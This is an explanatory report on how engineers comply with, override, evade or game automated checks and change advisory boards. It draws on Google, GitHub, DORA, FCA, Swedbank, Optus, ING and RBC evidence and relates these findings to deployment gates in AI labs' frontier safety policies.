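# Automated Checks and Review Boards: What Engineers Follow, What They Evade, and What It Means for AI Lab Safety Policies

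## Kinds of control and the ways people respond to them

Organisations that build software, cars, aircraft or AI models control work before it is used. Some controls are automated checks, in which a program tests the work and passes it, attaches a warning or blocks it, without a person deciding. Others are review boards, groups outside the team whose approval the team needs before it can go ahead. Evidence from software companies, factories, hospitals, spaceflight and car making shows that people obey some automated checks almost always, override others about half the time and game a few. There is more evidence that boards are slow or approve nearly everything than that people evade them. This only partly supports what engineers often say, which is that people obey the checks and find ways round the boards. These findings now matter to AI companies, whose rules for releasing new models depend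 on both kinds of control.

### From a change in code to a released model

To change a piece of software, a programmer edits its source code and saves the edits as a commit, a labelled set of changes that colleagues can inspect and undo. In code review, a colleague reads the change and either approves it or asks for corrections. Around the same time, a server builds the program with the change included and runs the team's tests on it. Continuous integration means doing this for every small change. The team then merges the change into the main version of the code, and deployment puts the new version on the machines that serve users.

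Google's *Binary Authorization for Borg* describes how, as of May 2024, the company checked code before running it on Borg, the system that runs its programs across its data centres. Most of Google's code needs approval from at least one engineer other than its author. An isolated build system then turns the code into a program and signs a certificate recording which source files went into it. When someone asks Borg to run the program, an automated check compares the certificate with the policy for that service. The program runs only if the certificate meets the policy, even if the person asking has the authority to deploy. Google built the check to guard against insider risk, meaning an employee acting alone or someone using an employee's stolen credentials.

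AI companies have a comparable control called a deployment gate, a condition that a system must meet before the company releases it or uses it internally. Many gates come from a frontier safety policy, a developer's published rules for testing its most capable models and for what must happen when they reach set danger levels. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with such a policy in December 2025, nine of which had set conditions for halting deployment. OpenAI's policy at that date ruled out deploying a model with "High" capability in a dangerous field until safeguards had sufficiently reduced the risk. A model has High capability if, for example, it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. California's Senate Bill 53 goes further than voluntary promises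 by requiring large developers to publish such a framework and comply with it.

AI labs' safety policies differ in how much weight they give to test scores. METR found that xAI and Magic rely heavily on benchmark scores, while Microsoft uses qualitative thresholds. Someone also has to judge whether a safeguard is sufficient, so these policies combine testing with human review.

### How much choice each control leaves

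A hard block is an automated check that the person doing the work cannot override. A single setting can determine whether a check is a hard block. GitHub, the most widely used code-hosting service, lets a team require certain tests to pass before anyone merges a change (*About protected branches*). By default, the project's administrators can merge even if the tests haven't passed, but the team can apply the rule to them too by ticking one more box.

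An overridable block stops the work until the person fixes the problem or explicitly bypasses the check. GitHub's push protection, for example, scans code for passwords and access keys before the code reaches the shared repository. According to GitHub's *About bypass requests for push protection*, contributors can bypass the block at their own discretion unless the organisation has turned on "delegated bypass". That option adds a small human review to the automated check by sending each bypass request to designated reviewers.

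A warning reports a violation but lets the work proceed. Google first ran its deployment check this way to avoid disrupting running services. The warnings revealed outdated software, but the operations team ended up spending more time fixing problems than preventing them. For new projects, Google now typically enforces the check from the start.

The remaining controls depend on people. Peer review is approval by a colleague who knows the work, usually given inside the development tool. A review board sits outside the team. The best-known example in software is the change advisory board, which approves changes to a company's live systems. Boards are at the permissive end of the scale, even though they can refuse a project outright and a warning cannot, because the people doing the work often decide whether it needs to go to the board, when to send it and how to describe it. A block built into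 the deployment path takes most of those decisions away from them.

Automated checks still leave some judgements to people. At Google, the owners of a service write the policy it has to meet, although a colleague must review that policy like any other code. Services with no access to sensitive data may run under looser rules or with the check turned off. Deciding which data counts as sensitive takes the same sort of judgement as deciding what counts as a major change.

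### What people do when they meet a control

The simplest response is compliance. When a test fails, the programmer fixes the code and runs the test again. An override uses a bypass built into the control. For example, a Google engineer can deploy unreviewed code during an outage by using an emergency flag and entering a justification. Evasion means avoiding the control altogether, either by not submitting the work or by classifying it as exempt. A team might label a risky change "routine" so that the board never sees it.

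Gaming means meeting the letter of a check while defeating its purpose. CyBOK's *Human Factors*, a chapter in a reference work on computer security, mentions employees who install software that jiggles the mouse pointer so that their screens never lock. The locking rule is still in force, but anyone who walks past can use an unattended computer. *Developing Security Metrics for Automated Compliance Checking* (2026) links this problem to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure loses its value once people treat it as a target. A team under automated audit may improve its metrics without much improving its security. The paper adds that human auditors may similarly dwell on whatever is easy to verify.

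Reviewers can also fail by rubber-stamping, which means approving work without examining it, as when a colleague approves a 2,000-line change a minute after receiving it. Unexamined code can also get through by accident. On GitHub, an approval can remain valid after the author adds new code, unless the team has turned on a setting that cancels stale approvals or one that requires a new approval of the latest changes.

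These responses concern only whether people obeyed a control. Two other questions are whether it worked, meaning that it caught what it was built to catch, and whether it achieved its purpose. For example, developers obey a scanner that looks for access keys in code if they remove the keys it flags. The scanner works if it finds most of the real keys and flags few harmless strings. Its purpose is to keep intruders out of the company's systems, and an intruder may still have got in by another route. Developers may obey a scanner that misses most keys, and a developer who overrides it because the "key" is a dummy value for a test has done no harm. Google's deployment check can establish that code went through the required process, but not that anyone reviewed it carefully.

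### Why people comply

One influential account treats people's willingness to comply with rules as limited. For *The Compliance Budget*, Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008) interviewed 17 employees of two large companies about why they did or did not follow security policies. The employees weighed the actual and expected drawbacks and benefits to themselves, as well as those they perceived for the organisation. The paper proposed that managers treat this willingness like a financial budget, because it limits what security measures can achieve. *Confident yet Concerned* (2026) restates the idea by saying that people past their limit may refuse to comply or look for ways round the requirements.

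CyBOK explains why people may skip security tasks. They regard production tasks, such as getting a quotation to a customer, as their job, and experience the "enabling" tasks that protect the organisation as interruptions. A password takes seconds to type, but an employee who has forgotten it over a holiday and waits twenty minutes for the help desk may not finish the day's work. Safety procedures, training courses and regulatory paperwork use up the same patience, so people may skip a demand they would tolerate on its own.

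On this account, the time and effort a control takes matter more than whether a machine or a committee runs it. Almost everyone should comply with a fast check that raises few false alarms, but a noisy one that interrupts a programmer twenty times a day should fare badly. A board that takes weeks should tempt people to go around it, though one that meets quickly and seldom might do well. Seventeen interviews cannot show how large anyone's budget is, but *Comply or die is dead*, a larger study based on interviews with 126 employees and a survey of 1,256, supports this account. It identified the perceived conflict between security and productive work as the key driver of non-compliance.

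People who evade a rule may still care about its purpose. In *Learning from "Shadow Security"*, Kirlappos, Parkin and Sasse (2014) analysed 118 interviews at a multinational company. They found that employees who thought they could not comply often created their own substitute protections, usually out of sight of management, which the paper calls shadow security. Thirty-seven employees wrote down passwords for systems they rarely used and then took some care to protect the note. Thirteen described the use of colleagues' accounts while access requests were pending; one newcomer got his own access after about four months, when he was about to leave the team. When an automated filter blocked incoming documents, others asked the sender to change the file extension.

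So the same workforce evaded a slow approval process and gamed a technical block, in both cases because the control got in the way of their work. Kirlappos and colleagues accept that "hard" technical measures may prevent such workarounds, but warn that these measures cause resentment and deepen the divide between staff and the security department. The interviews show that such workarounds existed and why people resorted to them, but the counts are not rates for the whole company, since the participants had volunteered in response to a newsletter.

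Research on crime suggests instead that people comply when they expect to be caught if they don't. The National Institute of Justice's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016) calls the certainty of being caught "a vastly more powerful deterrent than the punishment". *Perceptual Deterrence* (Tyler, 2024), a research review by a Yale social psychologist, ranks certainty first, the speed of punishment second and its severity last. Tyler cites an estimate that a perceived risk of being caught below roughly 30 percent has little or no effect. He also describes a publicised crackdown on drunk driving that reduced offences until drivers realised that the risk of being caught was still low.

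This account best fits the saying about checks and boards. An automated check can inspect every change, so an engineer who breaks the rule it tests can expect to be caught every time, while a board that hears only about the work teams bring to it detects very little by itself. However, Tyler calls the effects of deterrence weak overall. In one study of drug laws, differences in perceived risk explained about five percent of the variation in drug use. It is also unclear how well the findings carry over to offices. *Cyber Security Behaviour In Organisations* (2020) describes an early study suggesting that stated penalties improve security behaviour, but reports that other studies have challenged it.

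Tyler thinks legitimacy matters more. People follow rules when they believe the authority is entitled to make them, and they base that belief largely on whether they could put their case, whether the decision-maker was neutral and consistent, and whether anyone explained the decision. Blader and Tyler, in an article for NYU Stern, tested this idea in two studies, one using 540 questionnaires from a division of a multinational bank and the other a large sample of workers across the United States. They distinguished compliance, meaning ordinary rule-following, from deference, meaning following a rule even when nobody will know. In the bank, legitimacy and shared values predicted rule-following better than surveillance and sanctions did. The second study found the same for deference and rule-breaking, but surveillance and sanctions had the stronger influence on compliance, contrary to what Blader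 and Tyler had predicted.

That exception suggests that monitoring encourages the behaviour it monitors more effectively than it encourages good conduct elsewhere. A board that listens to a team and explains its reasons might get more cooperation than an automated check would, including candour about work that no check covers. A board that seems arbitrary, or knows less than the engineers it reviews, would lose that advantage. Neither study tested committees or software checks, so this is an extrapolation from how employees regard their supervisors and employers.

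### Counting overrides and evasions

An override usually leaves a record. When a Google engineer uses the emergency flag, the system logs the job, the stated justification and a snapshot of the code, and notifies the central security team and the team that owns the service. GitHub announced in *Push protection bypass request details are included in the REST API* (2024) that audit logs would also identify the reviewer of a bypass request. Anyone with access to such logs can calculate the bypass rate by dividing the number of bypasses by the number of blocks.

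If a team evades a review board by never submitting a change, the change doesn't appear in the board's minutes, and nobody knows how many changes the board should have seen. Such cases tend to be discovered when they cause damage. ASIS International's *Catching Rogue Configuration Changes* (2008) reports an analyst's example of a bank that could not process transactions for four days after an unauthorised change and lost millions of dollars. To estimate how often people evade a board, an investigator needs a separate record of every change made to compare with the list of approved ones. Without that record, a 50 percent bypass rate for a scanner cannot be compared with a handful of known evasions of a board, and the scanner may look worse only because its bypasses are visible.

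Logs of automated checks also miss some evasion, because a gamed check is recorded as a pass. On GitHub, a required test counts as satisfied if its status is "skipped" or "neutral", and anyone with write access can set a test's status unless the team has specified which application may report it. Interviews and questionnaires can reveal behaviour that logs miss, but they rely on people to report their own rule-breaking. Blader and Tyler collected supervisors' ratings in their second study for that reason, though supervisors are poorly placed to rate what employees do unobserved. An absence of complaints is also weak evidence. At the company that Kirlappos and colleagues studied, eight employees said the concerns they reported seemed to go unnoticed.

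A hard block has a compliance rate close to 100 percent by design, so the rate does not show whether engineers agree with the block. *S3C2 Summit 2025-07* (2026) reports that participants in a 2025 meeting on government software security said compliance requirements had done a great deal to improve security but were "not motivating". Evidence of agreement has to come from places the block does not reach, such as whether engineers run the same test on a project where nobody requires it.

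## Change advisory boards in banks and software companies

A change advisory board is a group of managers and specialists who decide whether and when a change to live systems may go ahead. Many banks have one, as do other large companies that follow the Information Technology Infrastructure Library (ITIL), a widely used set of guidelines for running IT services.

### How a change reaches the board

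*Learning from Change* (Kapel, Lennartz and colleagues, 2026) describes the change process at ING, a Dutch bank with more than 15,000 engineers. An engineer first logs the change as a ticket, with enough detail for others to judge it. The team then assesses how likely the change is to fail, how much damage a failure would do and which other teams it affects. Software uses the ticket and an inventory of the bank's systems to calculate a risk score from 0 to 100. Next, an approval group decides whether the change is ready, and the product owner formally accepts its quality and risks. If both approve, the team deploys the change within an agreed time window, checks that it works and reverses it if it doesn't.

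Only some changes go through this full process. *Implementing Technology Change* (2021), a review by the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), defines four types. A standard change is routine and low-risk, so the company authorises it in advance. A normal change goes through the full process. A major change carries a high risk or could do great damage, and usually needs approval from management and the board. An emergency change must be made as soon as possible, for instance to end an outage, and follows a faster process.

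*Remark and administrative fine* (2023), a decision by the Swedish financial regulator Finansinspektionen, describes the internal rules of Swedbank, Sweden's largest bank by number of customers. The rules required the bank's change advisory board to consider what would happen to online and mobile banking if a change failed, what the team had done to reduce the risk, and whether the timing was sensible given when people receive their salaries.

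Approvers may not have long for such questions. *SENTRY* (Arulpragasam, Henrysson and colleagues, 2026) reports that at the Royal Bank of Canada, about four approvers look at each request and a review takes ten minutes on average. In that time an approver may have to consult several unconnected systems to find out what else depends on the software and whether it has failed recently.

### Why auditors ask for approval

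Auditors like approval by an outsider because it separates duties, which means that someone other than the author must approve a change. Without this separation, a programmer could change a payment system to send money to their own account and release the change without anyone else checking it. DORA (DevOps Research and Assessment), a research programme at Google, notes that compliance managers typically want evidence that the right people authorised every change. A board's decisions provide that evidence.

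Several sets of rules contain this requirement, including the security standard for companies that handle card payments. Since 2025, an EU law on digital resilience has also required financial firms to record, test, assess and approve all changes in a controlled way. ING applies the "four-eyes" principle, under which at least two independent reviewers must approve each change.

None of this makes a board necessary. Separation of duties requires a second person, who can be a colleague on the same team. DORA says peer review inside the development tool meets the requirement if the tool records who wrote the change and who approved it. This record may be easier to audit than a board's because it refers to the exact code the reviewer approved.

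### What DORA's survey found

The best-known evidence against boards comes from DORA's *Accelerate State of DevOps* (2019), a survey of almost 1,000 people who build and run software. Respondents reported how often their organisation released changes, how long a finished change took to go live, how long it took to restore service after a failure, and what percentage of changes caused a failure that needed fixing. Cluster analysis then sorted respondents into four groups. The "elite" group, 20% of respondents, released changes several times a day and got a change live in less than a day. The "low performers", 12% of respondents, released changes between once a month and once every six months. Typically, 46–60% of their changes caused failures, compared with 0–15% for the elite group.

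DORA built two new measures of how organisations approve changes. The "heavyweight" measure captured whether significant changes needed approval from an outside body, such as a change advisory board, or from a senior manager. The "clear" measure captured whether team members knew every step from "submitted" to "accepted" for the changes they typically made, and were confident of getting them approved promptly. A process can be both heavyweight and clear, since a company can have a board whose procedure everyone understands.

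Respondents with a heavyweight process were 2.6 times as likely to be low performers, while those with a clear process were 1.8 times as likely to be in the elite group. The first figure is less damning than it may seem, because only 12% of all respondents were low performers. If half the respondents had a heavyweight process, about 17% of that half would be low performers, compared with 7% of the other half. Most organisations with a board would still be in one of the better groups.

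DORA also tested whether formal approval prevents failures, which is the main argument for boards, and found no evidence that it was associated with a lower failure rate. It did find support for one way approval might raise the rate. If each release has to wait for approval, teams release less often and put more changes into each release. A large release can break more things at once, and engineers have more places to look for the cause.

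### How far the survey supports the case against boards

Teams are classified as low performers partly on speed. A team that waits three weeks for a board to meet will score badly on the time a change takes to go live, and probably on how often it releases, however safe its changes are. The 2.6 figure therefore partly reflects how slow boards are. The "clear" measure also overlaps with the result, because it includes confidence that approval will come in good time.

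DORA's finding on failures avoids this problem, but the survey groups failure rates into wide bands, the lowest of which runs from 0 to 15%. British financial firms reported to the FCA that 1.6% of their changes caused an incident, and that even major changes did so less than 4% of the time. If a board halved a company's failure rate from 4% to 2%, the company would still be in the lowest band.

The survey also does not show whether the boards or the poor performance came first, because respondents described their organisations at a single moment. DORA observes that organisations often respond to failed releases by adding approvals. If so, troubled companies will have more boards even where the boards help. Company size could also distort the comparison. Organisations with more than 5,000 employees performed worse, which DORA attributes to heavyweight processes and to systems so entangled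 that a change in one disturbs another. Entangled systems could slow a company down by themselves and also give it a reason to set up a board.

DORA nevertheless makes a causal claim when it advises that adding approvals in response to failures "will make things worse". Its data are good evidence that boards delay work, but weaker evidence that they make systems less stable. A better test of the effect on stability would follow the same teams before and after their company abolished its board.

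The 2019 report also gives two inconsistent accounts of DORA's earlier research, both citing the same 2014 report. It first says that heavyweight approval was "negatively correlated with change failure rates", which literally means that companies with more formal approval had lower failure rates. In the next paragraph, it says that finding no link between formal approval and lower failure rates is "consistent with earlier research". The 2018 book *Accelerate*, as quoted in sysdesign-wiki's *The Swedbank Outage shows that Change Controls don't work*, reported "no correlation with change fail rate". The first statement is therefore probably a slip, and is too unreliable to cite as evidence for either side.

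### A million changes at British financial firms

The FCA used companies' own records instead of opinions. It asked 23 banks, insurers and other financial firms for figures on their changes and incidents in 2019, and analysed over a million changes. Nearly 68,000 were major changes, which led to about 2,600 incidents. That is a rate of 3.8%, compared with 1.6% for all changes.

Boards were one of the main controls on major changes. They approved more than 90% of the major changes they reviewed, and at some firms the board rejected none all year. The FCA said this "raises questions over the effectiveness" of boards as a safeguard. It suggested that many boards mostly coordinate changes without judging whether each one is safe.

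The higher incident rate for major changes is weak evidence of the boards' effect, because firms classify a change as major when they consider it risky, and the rate might have been even higher without a board. Firms at the FCA's workshops blamed the incidents on the complexity of these changes and the difficulty of breaking them into smaller parts.

A high approval rate doesn't prove rubber-stamping either. If 3.8% of major changes would cause an incident, a perfect board that rejected only those changes would still approve 96.2%. The table compares this board with three others, each reviewing 1,000 major changes.

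| What the board does | Approval rate | Failures it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Rejects exactly the 38 changes that would fail | 96.2% | 38 of 38 |
| Rejects 100 changes at random, when 38 of the 1,000 would fail | 90% | About 4 of 38 |
| Rejects 100 changes, all of which would have failed, while 3.8% of the approved changes fail | 90% | 100 of about 134 |
| Rejects nothing, when 38 would fail | 100% | 0 of 38 |

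Two boards can therefore both approve 90% of changes and see 3.8% of the approved changes fail, even though one prevents three quarters of the failures and the other a tenth. To tell them apart, an investigator would need to find out what would have happened to the rejected changes, for example by having engineers run them in a realistic test system.

The boards that rejected nothing are harder to defend. The average firm in the review made nearly 3,000 major changes that year and had about 110 incidents from them. A board that rejected nothing at such a firm would have approved all the changes that caused those incidents. It could still have helped in ways the approval rate doesn't measure, by postponing changes, sending plans back for more work or leading teams to prepare better because they expected questions.

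Approvers may also approve changes because they cannot tell which ones are dangerous. At ING, Kapel and colleagues compared 175,000 changes with the bank's records of serious incidents and found that about 2.4% of the changes had caused one. They then tested the risk score that the approval group receives. A careful approver who relied on this score would make poor decisions. Given one change that caused an incident and one that did not, the score ranked the dangerous one higher only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Of the changes it marked as high-risk, about 4% caused a serious incident.

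The FCA also found that firms whose arrangements for governing change were more than a year old had proportionally fewer incidents than firms with newer ones, which counts in favour of formal control. The sample is small, and boards are only one part of such arrangements. The objection to DORA's survey also applies here, since a firm may replace its rules after a bad year, which would make new rules look worse than they are. Still, the finding makes it hard to argue that formal governance is useless. People may need time to learn a procedure, which would fit DORA's result on clear processes.

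### Emergency changes as a way round the board

The emergency route is the most obvious place to look for evasion, because anyone who can call a change urgent faces less scrutiny. Firms in the FCA's review made over 33,000 emergency changes in 2019. These accounted for 3–5% of all changes, but at some firms the share was almost 20%.

If one in five of a firm's changes is an emergency, its engineers may be misusing the label, or its systems may keep breaking. The FCA found that firms with more outdated systems still in use made more emergency changes and had more of them go wrong. That favours the explanation that systems keep breaking, though old systems could also slow the normal process and so tempt engineers to avoid it.

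About 1.5% of emergency changes caused a new incident, slightly less than for changes in general. The FCA suggested that staff may take particular care in an emergency, or that they may not open a new incident when one is already open for the same fault. The rate would also be low if engineers were passing off safe, routine work as urgent. An auditor could test this by sampling emergency tickets and checking whether each one corresponded to a real outage or an urgent security flaw.

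DORA recommends making the normal process fast and reliable enough to handle emergencies too. Engineers would then gain nothing by exaggerating the urgency of their work.

### The change that Swedbank's board never saw

A team at Swedbank bypassed the bank's change advisory board. In February 2022 the EU adopted new sanctions against Russia that required banks to report certain information by 27 May. To prepare, Swedbank staff changed one of the bank's most critical systems on 28 April, and someone made a mistake when setting the system's parameters by hand.

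The error stopped about 1.7 million deposits, and almost 960,000 customers saw balances that seemed to be missing money. Around 160,000 of them could not make payments, at a time of the month when most people get their salaries and pay their bills. Swedbank confirmed early on 30 April that the balances were correct, but the repairs had caused further errors that delayed 2.1 million payments and credited some customers with twice the cash they had deposited. The bank did not consider all the technical faults fixed until 4 May.

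Finansinspektionen found that the staff had made no formal change request, assessed no risks and prepared no recovery plan. The change needed the board's approval because it took place outside the bank's normal maintenance window, but nobody asked the board. Nobody told the outside supplier that had built the system either, although the supplier had earlier expressed doubts about the change. Swedbank told the regulator that it had a sound process and several layers of checks on whether staff followed it. Finansinspektionen replied that none of those checks had caught this change, and fined the bank 850 million kronor.

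The staff evaded the board, but the decision does not establish why. They may have wanted to save time or thought that a parameter setting did not count as a change. The regulator investigated only this incident, so it treated the violation as a single event and drew no conclusion about how often Swedbank's staff skipped the process.

The board might not have prevented the outage. Its members would have reviewed a plan, which would not have shown a wrong parameter entered on the night. But they might well have questioned the date, and the rules would have required a recovery plan. Swedbank thought that skipping the process had probably slowed its analysis of the fault and made the effects worse.

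Afterwards the bank introduced compulsory annual training on the process. It also began building a function into the system to make sure staff followed the process. Like Google's deployment check, such a function could stop a change that lacks the required approval.

### Other evidence of evasion

A telecommunications case shows how mislabeling a change can reduce the review it gets. In September 2025, a firewall upgrade at the Australian operator Optus disrupted calls to the emergency number, and only 150 of 605 attempted calls connected. According to a trade newsletter's account of the independent review, republished by the Australian telecommunications society TelSoc, Optus's contractor Nokia had classed the work as both urgent and "no impact", a combination that the reviewer, Kerry Schott, considered unjustified. As a result, the work skipped a deeper engineering review and did not go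 to senior members of the change advisory board.

Schott counted the classification among at least ten mistakes. Nothing in the account suggests that anyone chose it to escape scrutiny, but the harm would have been the same if someone had. In July 2026 the Australian communications regulator took Optus to court, alleging that the company had breached two legal obligations on 1,005 occasions (ACMA, 2026).

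Deliberate avoidance is easier to see in an older study of a small project. *Managing Requirements Change the Informal Way* (Hussain, Zowghi and colleagues, 2016) reports a ten-month study of a software company with a client in the United States and developers in Pakistan. The company required a formal review whenever the client asked to change the agreed design, but the team accepted many such requests without a form, a record or an extra charge. It entered 95 requirements in the official workbook, an estimated 20% of the total. Six of the eight participants said they lacked the time to update the design documents with every change.

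This is evidence that informal changes can become normal, but it comes from one project, and the formal process existed mainly to control costs and scope. The developers also weren't hiding the changes from their managers. The company's chief executive acted as the client's representative and had reasons to keep the client happy.

Engineers can also make a change look safer than it is when they submit it. At the Royal Bank of Canada, engineers fill in a questionnaire about the risks of their own change. Arulpragasam and colleagues call such questionnaires "easy to game", because anyone who understands the scoring can choose answers that lower the result. The questionnaire identified only about 20% of the changes that went on to cause major incidents. This low rate does not prove that engineers game the questionnaire, since an honest engineer may not know which other systems depend on the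 one they are changing. The paper does not measure how often engineers choose answers to lower the score.

The evidence of evasion consists of two serious incidents in which work never reached the right reviewers, one small study of routine avoidance, an allegation of gaming, and some figures on emergency changes that have several possible explanations. It proves that evasion happens and can be very costly, but not how common it is. ING's release software keeps some of the records needed to compare the changes made with those approved, but release data existed for only 23.1% of the changes that Kapel and colleagues studied.

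### A different job for the board

DORA recommends that boards stop approving individual changes. Instead, a colleague would review each change as it enters the shared code, as already happens with most code at Google, and automated tests would check for faults. Companies could add automatic limits, such as one that blocks any change likely to raise computing costs above a set amount, even if a colleague has approved it. The board would keep teams informed of one another's plans and help them improve their procedures. It would also advise on decisions that belong to senior management, such as whether to launch a product early despite a greater risk of failure.

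The FCA's comparison with flight control suggests many boards already do something like the coordinating part of this job. Its data also support DORA's preference for small changes, since firms that made smaller, more frequent releases had better results. The evidence for changing a company's whole way of working is less clear. Firms that described more of their development as DevOps, in which the same people build and run the software, had a slightly higher failure rate, though the FCA considered the sample too small to be conclusive. Peer review can also fail, as it did at Optus, where the faulty procedure passed three reviews before the work began.

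Recent work at banks keeps the board but tries to focus it on the riskiest changes. Kapel and colleagues trained models on ING's past changes and suggest handling low-risk changes automatically so that experts can concentrate on the rest. Given a dangerous change and a safe one, their best ranking model placed the dangerous one first 71% of the time, clearly better than the existing score. However, for every model, at least 95% of the changes it flagged did not cause a serious incident.

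In a test on 203 past changes, the Royal Bank of Canada's model caught 22 of the 35 that had caused major incidents, or 63%, and wrongly flagged 18 of the other 168. Dangerous changes are far rarer in daily work, so a larger share of the model's flags would be false alarms. If one change in 1,000 caused a major incident and the model performed equally well, then among 100,000 changes it would catch 63 of the 100 dangerous ones and wrongly flag about 10,700 others. A board would have to examine roughly 170 flagged changes for each dangerous one it found.

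Arulpragasam and colleagues recognise that reviewers may stop trusting the tool if it raises too many false alarms. They propose it as an aid to approvers, with people still making the final decision. Both banks tested their models on past changes, so it is not yet clear whether boards that use them will prevent more incidents.

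## Code analysis at Google and Facebook

Static analysis tools scan source code, without running it, for patterns that usually mean a mistake. They check the code itself, whereas a change advisory board judges a change from a description of it. Google and Facebook each tried several ways of showing engineers the results, sometimes changing only where and when the same tool's warnings appeared. Their experience helps explain why engineers act on some automated checks and ignore others.

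### A test that could never fail

Programmers often add a line that stops a program if a value it needs is missing. In the programming language Java, Google's engineers can use the function `checkNotNull` for this. They give it the value to test, followed by the message to show if that value is missing. For a user's identification number, `uid`, the correct line is:

`checkNotNull(uid, "uid was null")`

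Some engineers wrote the two parts the wrong way round:

`checkNotNull("uid was null", uid)`

This line checks whether the message is missing, which it never is, so the check always passes and the program continues even when the number is missing. The compiler, which turns source code into a runnable program, accepts both versions because both are valid Java. Ordinary tests can miss the mistake because the line matters only when the number is missing, and a reviewer can easily overlook it. A program that checks for the correct order can find it easily.

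*Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (Sadowski, Aftandilian and colleagues, 2018) reports that Google made this the first check in Error Prone, a tool built into its Java compiler. By January 2018, 162 people had contributed 733 checks to it. Google had tried three times to make an earlier tool part of its engineers' daily work, with less success.

### Three attempts with FindBugs

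The earlier tool was FindBugs, which two American academics had created to look for common mistakes in Java programs. In 2006 Google began running it every night over all the company's code and listing the results on a dashboard. FindBugs found hundreds of bugs, but few engineers looked at the dashboard. Checking it was not part of their usual work, and they had trouble telling new problems from old ones.

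A small team then began sorting the warnings by hand and filing bug reports for the most important. In May 2009 Google held a company-wide "Fixit" week, in which hundreds of engineers reviewed 3,954 of the 9,473 warnings. They filed bug reports for 1,746 but fixed only 640, or 16% of the warnings they reviewed. Sadowski and colleagues conclude that many of the warnings identified real bugs, but that a significant fraction were not important enough to fix. Leaving a correct warning alone may be sensible, because code that is already running may show no visible problem and a repair can introduce a new fault.

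In its third attempt, Google moved the warnings into code review. Whenever an engineer sent a change to a colleague for review, FindBugs ran and posted its findings as comments next to the code. Engineers saw no reason to act on many of these comments and lost confidence in the tool. Each engineer could also filter the comments, so two people working on the same code might see different warnings. Google ended the experiment in 2011, when it replaced its review software. *Tricorder* (Sadowski, van Gogh and colleagues) reports that in 2014 only 35 developers ran FindBugs themselves from the command line, and 20 of them did so just once.

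Engineers did not have to act on the warnings, so ignoring them was not disobedience. Google's management typically does not require engineers to use static analysis.

### Errors in place of warnings

Meanwhile, the team responsible for Google's compiler for C++, another programming language, was having more success. The team found that Google's engineers ignored compiler warnings, which don't stop the compiler from producing a working program. It therefore made its new checks report errors, which do stop the compiler until someone fixes the code.

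A new error would also have broken every existing program that contained the mistake. To avoid this, the team ran each new check over all of Google's code and fixed every case before switching on the error. Error Prone's developers did the same. Software prepares the repairs, divides them into small changes and sends each one to the engineers responsible for that code, who review and approve it. In a survey of engineers who had received such repairs, 57% were happy to have them, 41% were neutral and 2% responded negatively, complaining of busywork.

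Google has since stopped showing compiler warnings for Java and C++ because it has "found repeatedly that developers ignore compiler warnings", according to its book on software engineering. Each check now either breaks the build, appears in code review or stays hidden.

Google also surveyed two groups of engineers about how serious the bugs were. One group had recently run into a compiler error, and the other had received a fix for the same problem in code already in the shared codebase. The first group considered 74% of the issues real problems and 6% critical, compared with 21% and none for the second group.

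Sadowski and colleagues favour a "survivor effect" as the explanation for these figures. By the time code reaches the shared collection, testing and review have probably caught the more serious bugs, so those that remain tend to be milder. The figures might also suggest that engineers take a bug more seriously while they are still writing the code, but the survey does not show how much timing alone affects their opinion of a warning. The survey is still a good argument for checking early, since engineers would otherwise spend time finding the serious bugs by slower methods.

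### Two standards for false alarms

After FindBugs, Google began judging its tools by how engineers reacted to them. Google counts a warning as an "effective false positive" if the engineer takes no positive action after seeing it, even if the warning is correct. Google does not count a mistaken warning as one if the engineer makes the suggested change anyway because it makes the code clearer.

Engineers can mistake a correct warning for a false one when it doesn't explain the problem. One Error Prone check told engineers that they had given too many values to a function that inserts values into text. About once a week, someone reported that the warning was wrong. It was right every time, because the function recognised only the placeholder `%s` and the engineers had used others. The complaints stopped after the team added to the message that only `%s` works.

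Google sets a stricter standard for a check that stops work than for one that adds a comment during review.

| | Compiler error | Comment in code review |
|---|---|---|
| Effective false positives allowed | None | Under 10% |
| What it may report | Only faults that make the code incorrect | Also style, clarity and other matters of quality |
| The repair | Easy, and automatic where possible | Clear, but may take more time and thought |
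| If the engineer does nothing | The program does not build | The reviewer can see the comment and withhold approval |

Sadowski and colleagues admit the 10% limit was somewhat arbitrary at first, though it matched the limit for similar systems at other companies.

The comments come from Tricorder, a system that runs many different analyses on each change under review. The change's author can apply a suggested repair with a click, the reviewer can click "Please fix", and either can click "Not useful". In 2015, if "Not useful" made up 10% or more of these clicks for an analysis, its developers had to improve it. If the share rose above 25%, Google could switch the analysis off immediately. The people who write the checks therefore have to satisfy the engineers they interrupt. A change advisory board that kept delaying safe changes would face no such penalty unless its company created one.

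In January 2018, Tricorder analysed about 50,000 changes a day. Each day, engineers clicked "Please fix" more than 5,000 times, applied about 3,000 automatic repairs and clicked "Not useful" 250 times, which was about 3% of these responses. Google's book gives the overall rate of effective false positives as just below 5%.

Clicks are a poor measure of whether engineers follow the comments, however, because an engineer can ignore a comment without clicking on anything. Suppose each click concerned a different comment, and engineers silently ignored another 5,000 comments a day. The click rate would still be 3%, but about 40% of the comments would be effective false positives by Google's own definition. Clicks can also miss fixes, because many engineers fix the problem in their own editor before a reviewer sees it. Sadowski and colleagues list both problems in the Tricorder paper and treat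 the clicks mainly as a sign of annoyance.

Changes in the code are better evidence. After Tricorder began to flag one kind of unnecessary C++ code, the number of cases across Google fell sharply as engineers stopped writing it and removed old examples. For other checks in the same group, the number of cases fell or stopped growing.

Engineers also seem to agree with some of the checks. By January 2018, 2,500 projects had switched on at least one of about 70 optional analyses. Some teams had asked for particular checks to block their own changes, usually highly specific ones that raised no false alarms. These teams had a choice, so their requests are better evidence of engineers' opinions than compliance with a compiler error is.

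### The same analysis in two places

Facebook uses a tool called Infer to look for bugs in its mobile apps and other software. Infer can follow a value through several functions and files. For example, it can connect a function that sometimes returns nothing to a line several steps away that will crash as a result.

At first, Facebook ran Infer every night on all the code for its Android app. Infer's developers looked through the results and assigned 20 to 30 issues to the engineers they thought best able to fix them. The engineers fixed almost none of these issues, even though the developers believed that fewer than 20% of the reports were false alarms.

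The developers then ran Infer on each change when an engineer submitted it for review, and posted the results as comments. Engineers now fixed more than 70% of the issues, although the analysis and its rate of false alarms were the same.

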